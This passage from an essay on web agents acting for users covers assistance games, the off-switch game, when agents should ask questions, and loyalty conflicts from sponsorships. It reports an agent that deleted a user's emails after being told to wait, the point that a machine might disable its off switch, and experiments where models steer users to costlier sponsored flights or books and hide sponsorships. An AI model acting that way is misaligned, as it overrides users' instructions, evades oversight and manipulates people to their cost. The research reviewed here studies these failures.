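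They argue that the goals people give to machines are incomplete for similar reasons, and that this is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the task in an empty room, so when a vase later stands in its path, it knocks the vase over, because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract pays only per box would walk around it. Her contract has implied terms as well as written ones, and she infers the implied terms from what her community would punish. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

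From this they conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will draw on norms from outside the stated goal. They think writing a community's norms into the machine is as impossible as writing the complete contract. Whether breaking the vase is acceptable, for instance, may depend on whether the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, or whether those patients consider the vase sacred. The machine would instead need to predict how the people around it would judge an act, and count predicted condemnation as a loss.

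Web agents can now predict what a user left unsaid more easily than they can give those predictions enough weight against the stated goal. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people travel, so it can infer without being told that three nights in Lisbon should be consecutive. Weighting is harder because a model, unlike an employee, doesn't risk losing a job if it neglects what the user left unsaid.

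But shared norms fill only the gaps that most people would fill the same way. An agent can't use them to infer whether someone who asks for three nights in Lisbon wants a refundable rate, because travellers differ. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, one agent that could not ask questions completed 65.2 percent of tasks when the instructions were detailed and none when they were ambiguous. Some agents met a good share of the individual requirements by guessing from general knowledge but still failed every task. An agent needs information from the user to fill gaps that depend on that user's preferences.

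### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a formal model of a machine that tries to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has the following parts:

- *S*, the states the world can be in, such as which rooms are still free and what the agent has booked.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human (typing, answering, approving) and to the machine (searching, asking, paying).
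- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ, the possible values of a *reward parameter* θ, which describes what the person wants. Only the person observes θ.
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the payoff. Both parties receive the same one.
- *P*₀(*s*₀, θ), the probabilities of the starting states and of the values of θ, which both parties know.
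- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that discounts later payoffs.

At each step both parties see the state, act, and receive *R*. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each party, that maximizes the expected total of discounted payoffs. The definition does not specify whether *R* stands for the user's informed preferences, her well-being or something else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ, which is the probability it assigns to each possible value of θ.

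The person and the machine share the same reward, so the person benefits from teaching and the machine from learning, though neither is rewarded for teaching or learning itself. In the paper's example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any mix, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value as equally likely. If the human considered only the value of her own items, she would make two paperclips. The robot would infer that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. Similarly, a traveller who adds "my dates might move" spends a few seconds typing to avoid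 a much larger mistake.

The assumption that she observes θ is doubtful. Saracay and colleagues, who ran the sweater study, treat a preference as something the agent's questions and examples help build. Scale has been another obstacle. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), early work on solving such games used about ten or fewer possible values of θ, whereas its own test environment has around 10⁴⁰⁰. Even those values form a fixed list, and nobody has listed everything a traveller could want. The game is therefore more useful as a standard for judging web agents than as a method for building them.

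### The off-switch result

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small assistance game to ask when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. In the hotel case, the agent has found a room and can book it at once, propose it and wait, or give up. Let *U* be what the booking is worth to the traveller compared with no booking. She knows *U*, while the agent has only a probability for each value. The payoffs to both are:

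| The agent's move | She approves | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the room is worth 50 to her and a 0.3 chance that it is worth −80. Booking at once has an expected value of 35 − 24 = 11. If the agent waits, she approves only the good room, so the expected value is 35. Waiting gains 24, the expected loss that her refusal prevents. In general, the gain over the better of booking at once and giving up is the smaller of two amounts: the expected loss from bad bookings that she would stop, and the expected benefit from good bookings that the agent would miss by giving up. Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative.

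This gives an agent a reason to let its user stop it, even without a separate rule that it must. But the proof depends on several assumptions. The agent must aim at her payoff and be unsure of it. She must know *U* and refuse exactly when it is negative. If she refused at random, waiting would yield an average of booking and giving up, which could not beat the better of the two. Waiting must not itself lower her payoff. Finally, her answer must be the agent's only source of information about what she wants, which is not true of a web agent with access to her email. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that with another source, the machine might do better to disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide.

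They also examine a person who makes mistakes, more often when less is at stake. Let the agent's belief about *U* be a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and let π(*U*) be the probability that she approves a booking worth *U*. The gain from waiting is then

σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*),

where π′ is the slope of π and *C* is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely her approval follows the booking's real worth. The second is what the agent would expect to lose if her corrections were random. An agent that is nearly certain and serves an erratic person should not wait, and in one case this is clearly right: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. For adults the result is less comfortable, because an agent that is wrongly certain will treat its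 user's corrections as errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that when people are only partly rational, a machine must be uncertain if it is to leave its switch alone.

### What a question is worth

An agent can also ask about θ directly. Suppose it has found two rooms within the budget. One is non-refundable and is worth 100 to the traveller if her plans are firm but 20 if they may change. The other is refundable and is worth 70 either way. The agent puts the chance that her plans are firm at 0.6.

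| | Plans firm (0.6) | Plans may change (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the non-refundable room | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Book the refundable room | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Ask, then book the better room | 100 | 70 | 88 |

If it acts at once, the agent can do no better than 70. If it asks first, it can expect 88, before counting the cost of the question. It should therefore ask if reading and answering cost her less than 18. The general formula for this *value of information*, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, is

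E[max *U*(*a*, θ)] − max E[*U*(*a*, θ)],

the expected value of choosing the best action *a* after learning θ, minus the value of the best action chosen without learning it.

If *p* is the probability that her plans are firm, the question is worth 30*p* when *p* is at most 0.625 and 50(1 − *p*) when *p* is higher. Its value peaks at 18.75, where the agent is indifferent between the rooms, and falls to 5 when *p* is 0.9. Uncertainty justifies asking only when the answer could change the agent's decision. If both hotels include breakfast, the agent gains nothing by finding out whether she wants it, however uncertain it is. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a test on this principle. A solver computes how much each missing fact could change the best decision, so nobody has to judge by eye which questions were good.

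The calculation also shows that approving a proposal is different from answering a question. Suppose the agent shows the traveller one of the two rooms and asks only whether to book it. If her choice is between that room and no room, she approves whichever one she sees, because either is better for her than none, and the agent learns nothing about her plans. A confirmation step can let her stop a bad booking, but it won't help her get a better one unless she knows the other choices.

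Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language-model agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the user's effort in answering it. They tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility where questions were heavily penalized. This is good evidence that the method works when experimenters supply the payoffs, but in a real booking the agent has to estimate them itself.

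### Wrong estimates and careless answers

Moderate errors in the agent's estimate do little harm. If a question costs the traveller 10, the agent will ask at any estimate of *p* between one-third and 0.8, and once she answers, the estimate no longer matters. Overconfidence does more harm. An agent that puts *p* at 0.9 when the right figure is 0.6 values the question at only 5, so it books the non-refundable room without asking, for an expected 68. Asking would have left her with an expected 78 after the cost of the question, and would also have exposed the error. If the agent has never considered some feature of the trip, such as the traveller bringing a dog, it has no estimate for it and will not ask about it. Underconfidence also does harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine less certain than its evidence warrants becomes ineffective, and more so as its number of options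 grows.

The figure of 88 also depends on the traveller answering correctly. If she does so with probability *q*, whatever her plans, and the agent follows her answer, the expected value is 50 + 38*q*. At *q* = 0.9 the question is worth 14.2 instead of 18, and at about 0.53 it is worth nothing. If she always clicks "firm" without reading, the agent books the non-refundable room every time, for an expected value of 68, slightly less than if it had never asked. An agent that knew her habit would ignore the click. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a machine can learn from a human action depends on its model of how the human chooses across all the cases she might face. The agent can therefore learn more from a careful reader's answer than from the same answer given in a hurry.

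People can also answer carefully and still be wrong, because they don't yet know what they want. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests agents on preferences that no direct question will reveal, so the agent must first show the user a relevant fact. The traveller may say her plans are firm until she learns that the refundable room costs only 15 euros more. A question that gives both prices is then better than "Are your plans firm?"

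### Repeated confirmations

Each prompt makes the next one more annoying, and people read it less carefully, which the discussion so far has ignored. The best figures come from programming agents, which ask permission before running commands on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that people read carelessly. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

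Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Still, independent studies support the same conclusion. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), failures of user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines, so an agent should not treat them as evidence of what the user prefers.

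If the traveller stopped bad bookings only as often as the testers stopped dangerous commands, the confirmation in the off-switch example would be worth about 3 instead of 24. She would probably do better, since a hotel's name and price are easier to judge than a line of code. Claude Code's users also rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed, which suggests that people are attentive when a prompt concerns something they care about and can understand. For a booking, one question that sets out the real choice will usually be worth more than six requests for approval along the way. An automated check can't replace that question, because it can recognise a command that would be dangerous for almost anyone but cannot find out whether this traveller's plans are firm.

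### Actions that nobody can undo

On the agent's own numbers, a question is not always worth more when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose a non-refundable room would be worth −200, instead of 20, if her plans changed. Asking is still worth 18, because the agent can fall back on the refundable room, worth 70. If the refundable room is sold out, the agent's best choice without asking is to book nothing, and asking is worth 60.

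Irreversibility matters more when those numbers are wrong. Suppose the agent puts the chance of firm plans at 0.95 when it is really 0.6, and asking a question lowers the payoff by 15. In both versions of the example, the agent books the non-refundable room without asking. With the original figures, the traveller is 2 worse off on average than with the refundable room. With −200 in place of 20, she is 90 worse off on average. This larger loss is the better argument for confirming every irreversible step, even when the agent calculates that it need not. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation where she could not.

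The timing of the check also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically ran a task from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result. By then, the traveller already has a room she can't cancel. An agent also has options between staying silent and interrupting. When information is missing, *AgentHabit* (2026) distinguishes agents that stop and wait for an answer from those that go ahead while asking, go ahead on an assumption they state, or go ahead on one they don't mention. With a refundable room, stating the assumption is often best. The agent books the room, tells the traveller it assumed her plans might change, and mentions the cheaper rate. She can correct the assumption when it suits her, as long as the cheaper room is still available.

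### Whether web agents ask

A recent experiment suggests that web agents seldom ask users questions, and that most of the questions they do ask aren't about what the user left out. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, such as finding information, ordering food or booking a stay. Another language model played 44 invented users, who restated the tasks in their own words and answered up to five questions per task. The nine models saw only this conversation, and met 44 percent of a task's requirements on average, compared with 69 percent when they received the original instruction. They asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, fewer than one for every five runs, and only 24 percent of those questions concerned a requirement the user had left out.

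The researchers then forced one of the nine, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before acting. Its average score on the invented people's requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. A model that must ask something may ask about the wrong thing, so this drop doesn't show that good questions are useless. The scoring also distorts the result. On action tasks with the original instruction, the forced question lowered the score from 0.583 to 0.472. This happened because the simulated users answered with new constraints, but the checker still marked the work against the original instruction.

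*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that saw through a person's smart glasses and worked on simulated copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. In 28 tasks, the request could refer to several things in view. The agent's first question brought a reply that settled which one the person meant, but asking used one of its 20 steps. The score depends only on the final state of the website, so an agent that guesses correctly without asking gets full marks. On such a test, a hotel agent that always booked the non-refundable room would be scored correct six times in ten.

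The users in the tests by Li and colleagues were language models, and real people may leave out more or answer less patiently. Among the cases where the agent did worse with a simulated user than with the original instruction, only 17.1 percent lost points solely because the user never mentioned a requirement. In 59.9 percent, the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong. In the hotel calculation, *q* therefore has to account for the agent's errors as well as the traveller's. If she says her plans may change and the agent still books the non-refundable room forty steps later, her answer has not helped.

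## Loyalty when the provider profits from a different choice

Loyalty is the duty to put the user's interests first, and a competent agent can fail in it just as a loyal agent can make mistakes. If a user says her plans may change and an agent books her a non-refundable room, it has made a mistake that it would make regardless of who paid for it. Another agent might understand her perfectly but disloyally book a worse hotel because that hotel pays a commission to the company running the agent.

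A loyal agent must also do more than obey. If the traveller names a hotel, the agent only has to do as she says. But if she asks for three nights in Lisbon for at most 450 euros, dozens of hotels meet the request, and the agent can pick the one that pays the provider most without disobeying her. It may even be following the provider's standing instructions, which can include a preference for partner hotels. Refusing whatever looks risky doesn't make an agent loyal either. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of agents that act for one party in front of another, includes a harmless task that an agent can fail only by refusing it. Without that task, an agent that refused everything would look perfectly loyal.

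### Taking the payment away

A choice is loyal with respect to a payment if the agent would make the same choice without the payment. Suppose hotel A is worth 80 euros more to the traveller than its price, and hotel B is worth 74 euros more than its price. Hotel B pays the provider 10 euros for a booking, and hotel A pays nothing. An agent that gives the payment a weight of *w* compares 80 with 74 + 10*w*, so it picks B once *w* exceeds 0.6. It would pick A without the payment, so choosing B is disloyal and leaves the traveller 6 euros worse off.

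An agent with a weight of 0.5 passes, because 79 is less than 80. But it would fail if B were worth 76, so one loyal choice does not show that the agent ignores commissions. In general, if the better hotel is worth *d* more to the user and the worse one pays *p*, the payment changes the choice when *w* is greater than *d*/*p*. An auditor therefore learns most from cases where the hotels are nearly tied and the payment is large. The damage from any one booking is also limited, since the agent accepts a worse hotel only when *d* is less than *wp*. At a weight of 0.5 and a payment of 10, the traveller loses less than 5. She is unlikely to notice a loss of that size, but a provider with millions of users could earn a great deal from such bookings.

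The test counts some harmless choices as disloyal. If the two hotels are worth exactly the same to her, any weight above zero makes the agent choose B, and she loses nothing. Letting a commission break ties would still create a problem, though a provider might reasonably ask for it. The agent estimates what each hotel is worth, so a provider that earns money from ties has a reason to find a lot of them. Lange would object even to an honest tie-break, because the provider's judgement would still be conflicted.

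Removing a payment must mean removing the provider's gain from it while leaving the user's terms unchanged. Suppose the provider passes 8 of the 10 euros on to the traveller as a discount. B is now worth 82 to her, so a loyal agent books it. Without the commission there would be no discount and the agent would choose A again, so the payment changes the choice, but only by making B better for her.

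The payment also must not influence any other part of the process, including the questions the agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a platform that asks about the attribute on which a sponsored product excels. In the Lisbon case, suppose that A is quiet and B serves an excellent breakfast. The agent asks whether the traveller likes a good breakfast and never mentions noise. She answers truthfully, and a separate program that has no information about the commission ranks B first because of her answer. Removing the payment from that program's input would change nothing, so an auditor would have to rerun the conversation from the first question. The paper tests the idea on synthetic cases, so it shows that such steering is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens. In some of its cases the sponsored product is the best one, which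 helps detect the opposite fault. An agent that avoided every paying hotel would have a negative *w*, and the payment would still be determining its choice.

### Hotels bidding for one agent

Economists use the term *common agency* for a situation in which several parties, the principals, try to influence one agent. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023) traces the general model to work by Bernheim and Whinston in the mid-1980s. In the version in *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026), the principals make offers simultaneously and independently, and the agent then does what is best for itself given all the offers.

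Hotel A can respond to B's payment with an offer of its own. Suppose that each hotel earns 10 from a booking and will give up all of it if necessary, and that *w* is 1. B's offer of 10 gives it a score of 84, so A has to offer a little over 4 to keep the booking. The traveller gets the better hotel, but A has paid for a customer it should have had anyway, and it may raise its prices to recover the money. Now suppose B earns 20 from a booking. A can reach a score of at most 90, and B beats it by offering a little over 16. Which hotel the traveller gets now depends partly on the hotels' profit margins, and a large margin may only mean that the room is overpriced. If *w* were zero, neither hotel would gain by offering anything.

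The traveller's money does not help her in this contest, because she pays the provider the same subscription, or nothing, whichever hotel the agent picks. Her interests count only as far as the agent's design gives them weight. Voters without a lobby are in a similar position in Grossman and Helpman's 1994 model, in which a government weighs contributions from interest groups against the general welfare. *Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication* (2017) shows that the problem reduces to the ordinary one with a single principal if the principals pool their offers, but a traveller and two rival hotels have no common offer to make.

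The user also knows less than the agent does about what the other principals have offered it. With one principal, economists can usually simplify the problem by supposing that she asks the agent for its private information and gives it an incentive to tell the truth. This *revelation principle* fails under common agency, because the agent's private information includes the other principals' offers as well as its own circumstances. A traveller who asks her agent only what it found out about the two hotels may not learn about the commission.

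According to *Governing AI Agents*, agency law deals mainly with what an agent owes a given principal and much less with conflicts among principals. An agent can serve several principals if they all give informed consent, but the paper describes getting specific consent from everyone who uses a popular AI agent as highly impractical. In its simplest example of a conflict, the same company operates both the AI agent negotiating a purchase for a customer and the one negotiating for the seller.

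### Platform agents and agent advocates

Because the provider sets *w*, much depends on which companies become providers. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025), a position paper, classifies intermediaries in three ways. The first is whether the intermediary is a *representative*, which acts for one principal as a lawyer should, or a *go-between*, which moves between several as a matchmaker does. The second is whether it advances its principal's interests or someone else's. The third is whether it only carries messages or also decides what the parties can do with each other. The paper argues that today's large platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and shape the dealings they mediate. A *platform agent* is an AI agent built on that pattern, while an *agent advocate* represents its user and acts only in her interests. Real agents will fall somewhere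 between these extremes.

They expect platform agents to be the default. Platform companies already have the users and the records of how those users work, which help in training agents. These companies have also spent billions on AI and want a return. A newcomer that takes business from them has a strong incentive to become a platform itself, and the incumbents can buy or undercut many of the others. Users will also find it hard to leave an agent that has learned their habits over several years.

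Events since then fit this forecast fairly well. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), an August policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, lists seven companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, that have put their own agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. Its main example is Amazon. In April 2025, Amazon introduced Buy for Me, which uses other companies' websites to buy products that Amazon does not carry, while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026, it combined these abilities into Alexa for Shopping, an agent that draws on a shopper's full purchase history, preferences and audio data.

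The shopper gets more choice and less typing. Amazon gains by keeping her in the app and collecting data on what she buys from competitors, and it could gain more by steering her towards its advertisers. Amazon does not tell her how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives. Genasci Smith and colleagues have identified a motive and an opportunity for steering, but have no evidence that Amazon's agent steers anyone. The counterfactual test would be hard for outsiders to run because there is no single payment to remove. They would have to compare the agent with another whose owner earned the same wherever the shopper bought. Under the definition in the W3C group's note, the part of the assistant that shops on outside websites is a user agent and owes her loyalty.

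Kapoor and colleagues want to change who controls the agent. It would run on the user's own machine or in an encrypted private cloud, so the user could see what it does and control the data it collects. It would use an open model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so that a provider could not quietly reverse its policy later. Shared protocols would let the agent work with any service. Regulators would stop platforms from blocking it and ensure that users could take their data elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues expect small companies to build agents for most people, since few would build their own. They also call for public investment in models and computing power, because the companies that make the best open models might stop releasing them.

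None of this sets *w* to zero. A model on the traveller's own laptop may still favour one hotel chain because of its training. But local execution and open models do let people run the test. If the sponsorship enters through the agent's instructions, anyone can delete that text, repeat the search and compare the answers. A preference that comes from training is harder to find, since there may be no version of the model without it.

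The paper responds to the objections that agents may never become reliable enough to matter, that websites may block them, and that people may prefer platform agents, which may be more convenient and better secured. Kapoor and colleagues reply that even some of the risks would justify moving towards advocates as far as safety allows. A more awkward objection is that a company selling agent advocates faces the same temptations as Amazon and may change direction once it has customers. Their only answers are the interventions they proposed earlier and the fact that a user-centred company can build an agent without the platforms' permission. They also concede that advocates would do nothing about fraud or harmful interactions between agents, but still call advocates an improvement that leaves nobody worse off. That seems too strong, since they accept that some users might lose convenience and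 security.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in November 2025, illustrates that loss. Its designers built it without safety guardrails, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait. No platform stood to gain from those deletions, so the agent served her badly even without a conflict of interest.

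### Flights at twice the price

Several recent experiments test what a model does when its instructions mention a sponsor. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of models, had 23 models play a booking assistant for a company that earns extra commission from certain airlines. The standing instructions encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model could offer two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in every trial, so a model's preference for a particular brand could not explain the results.

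Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. Newer models have since replaced all four. Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests usually lowered the rate, but often raised it for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which went above 90 percent. A provider therefore cannot count on an instruction to make an agent loyal.

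To find out what drove these choices, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted the probability of a sponsored recommendation to

σ(α + β × Δ*U* + γ × Δ*C*),

where σ turns any number into a probability. Δ*U* is what the user gains by taking the sponsored flight, which is negative because it costs more, and is closer to zero the richer she is. Δ*C* is what the company gains in commission. The ratio γ/β does the work of *w*, while α measures a pull towards the sponsored flight that neither gain explains. For most models α was moderate to high and β was positive, but γ was less consistent. The authors caution that a model which already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time has little room to respond to a larger commission.

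In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) replicated this part with GPT-3.5, an old model. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the rate by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from 500 to 200,000 dollars changed it by about 80. A model like this behaves as though being a sponsor were worth a fixed bonus, rather than trading the user's money against the provider's as an agent with a weight of *w* would. In the hotel example, it would choose B whenever the bonus exceeded 6, whether B paid 10 euros or 10 cents. If that holds for newer models, limiting the size of commissions would do little, and removing the sponsors from the instructions would do much more.

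Across the 23 models, users received the sponsored recommendation 64.1 percent of the time when their requests suggested a privileged background, compared with 48.6 percent when they suggested a disadvantaged one. This difference is odd because paying double for an equivalent flight is a loss for anyone, even if a richer traveller can bear it more easily.

In a second experiment by Wu and colleagues, the user asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Every model mentioned the sponsored alternative at least some of the time. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent of cases on average and left out the price in 21 percent, though the researchers found no false statements about the flights. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one, but it almost always omitted the sponsorship, so an agent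 can be fairly loyal without disclosing the sponsorship. In another experiment, the same model almost never recommended a sponsoring payday lender to a person in financial trouble, while every other model did so more than 60 percent of the time.

Maier and colleagues also tested ways for users to protect themselves. In the flight test, ten open-weight models chose the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, and two OpenAI models did so 53.0 percent of the time. Adding one sentence to the user's message, asking for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, cut these rates to 1.0 percent and zero. Most of that effect probably comes from telling the model how to choose. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table brought the open-weight models down to 2.4 percent, while asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser left them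 at 20.1 percent. A user who gives the model a rule for choosing is relying on it to follow instructions rather than to be loyal. That works when flights differ mainly in price, but the Lisbon traveller wants a good room and cannot reduce "good" to a rule.

The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model judged which flight each reply recommended. Depending on the model used, 47, 65 or 71 percent of the same thousand replies counted as recommending the sponsored flight, though the effect of the table request hardly varied. The travellers were also invented. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, notes that most work on AI shopping advice uses researchers' own queries and programming interfaces instead of the products that consumers see. The flight experiments show what models do when a company tells them to favour sponsors, but not that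 any provider has given such an instruction.

Where the sponsorship appears also matters. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) gave 17 open-weight models booking tasks in which the site moved an overpriced option to the top and labelled it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you". This barely changed what the models chose. Sponsorship in the standing instructions is much more effective, probably because, as Maier and colleagues suggest, developers train models to give those instructions priority. An agent may therefore resist the hotel's advertising but still follow the provider's. Ordinary quality tests would probably miss the provider's influence. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), prompting models to work advertisements into their answers lowered their scores by only about 2 percent on certain benchmarks.

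### Books nobody asked for

A model's recommendation can only harm people who follow it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page and others talked to one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Afterwards, they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The last column gives the scores for those answers, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

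| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

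Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the large effect came from giving the model a commercial aim. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books did not reduce that effect by a statistically significant amount. The model seems to have persuaded people largely by underselling the other books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had hedged about the others or described them flatly, although these are correlations and the model chose its own tactics. A web agent might similarly be able to steer a user towards one hotel just by describing another without enthusiasm.

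It is less clear whether the readers were worse off. When offered a dollar instead of the book, they kept the book about equally often in all five groups. After they learned which books were sponsored, about 5 percent more of those the chatbot had tried to persuade took the money, but most people who had kept their book still wanted it. The harm looks small if judged by revealed preference, but the advice was plainly disloyal by the counterfactual test, because the books it favoured had been chosen at random. The books were cheap and the experiment covered a single session, so it provides little evidence of how people would react to months of such advice or to a more expensive purchase.

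### Whose instructions come first

Advertising has already reached AI products. Maier and colleagues recount that Google began showing ads on desktop in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in May 2025, and that OpenAI started a pilot in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI promised that ads would be labelled, kept separate from the answers, and have no influence on them. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its responses. Neither company's promise gives users a way to check it. OpenAI is in effect claiming that *w* is zero for the answer itself. If that is true, Salvi and colleagues' second row, where placement alone moved few people, is a better guide to the effect than their third.

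The two companies also publish rules for how their models should treat competing instructions. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from developers (businesses that build products on the model), then instructions from users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally gives the most weight to Anthropic, then to these businesses, which it calls operators, and then to users, though it says this is not a strict hierarchy. W3C's rule nearly reverses this order, putting users first and the companies that build browsers well below them.

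W3C ranks interests, while the AI companies rank instructions, so a business can decide what its assistant will discuss without its profits outranking the user's welfare. Both companies also protect some of the user's interests. The Model Spec forbids the model to adopt revenue for OpenAI as a goal. The constitution lets operators restrict how Claude helps users, but not turn it against their basic interests, for instance by deceiving them in ways that harm them. Claude should also tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

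These protections would probably not save the Lisbon traveller her 6 euros. Suppose a travel company builds its agent on either model and tells it to prefer partner hotels. This looks like an ordinary business instruction, which a model normally follows without asking for reasons. The Model Spec's rule about OpenAI's revenue does not apply, because the commission goes to the travel company. Choosing a hotel worth 74 euros instead of 80 also hardly works against her basic interests. If she asks whether the hotel paid for its place, the agent should not lie to her, but she has to think to ask. W3C's duty of loyalty would rule out the preference for partner hotels itself.

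### The argument for a fiduciary duty

A company can rewrite its own rules, which is one reason to want a legal duty it cannot change, like a trustee's fiduciary duty. Robin Berjon argued in *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents* (2021) that browsers and other user agents should owe such duties to their users, and W3C's *Privacy Principles*, which he co-edited, take up the idea. Genasci Smith and colleagues extend the duty to AI agents but place it on the companies that develop and deploy them, because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages with.

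Their case begins with the user's dependence on the agent. She hands over the booking because she lacks the time or skill to do it, and she could check the result only by repeating the search. This premise is weak for a single hotel booking, as Lange's emphasis on reliance suggests, but stronger for someone whose agent handles her money every week.

A duty of loyalty requires discretion as well as dependence, since people depend on vending machines, which owe them no loyalty. A web agent has discretion because its instructions are always incomplete, so it can favor the provider's interests without violating them. Asking the user more often reduces that discretion, but an agent that asked about everything would save the user no work.

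Users mostly can't see the conflicts of interest that affect this discretion. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine a travel agent that reserves an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. A customer in a shop can at least see the alternatives. The book experiment supports the premise that users miss these conflicts well, because only 22.3 percent of the people whom the chatbot was openly trying to persuade reported noticing any bias.

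The usual remedy for a hidden conflict of interest is to disclose it. According to the brief, disclosure helps only consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike the terms. It helps even less with an autonomous agent, because the user may never see the options the agent rejected. The labels on the sponsored books are the best evidence so far that disclosure is weak, but a label beside a product is only one kind of disclosure, and nobody in that experiment saw a plain list of the books the model had played down.

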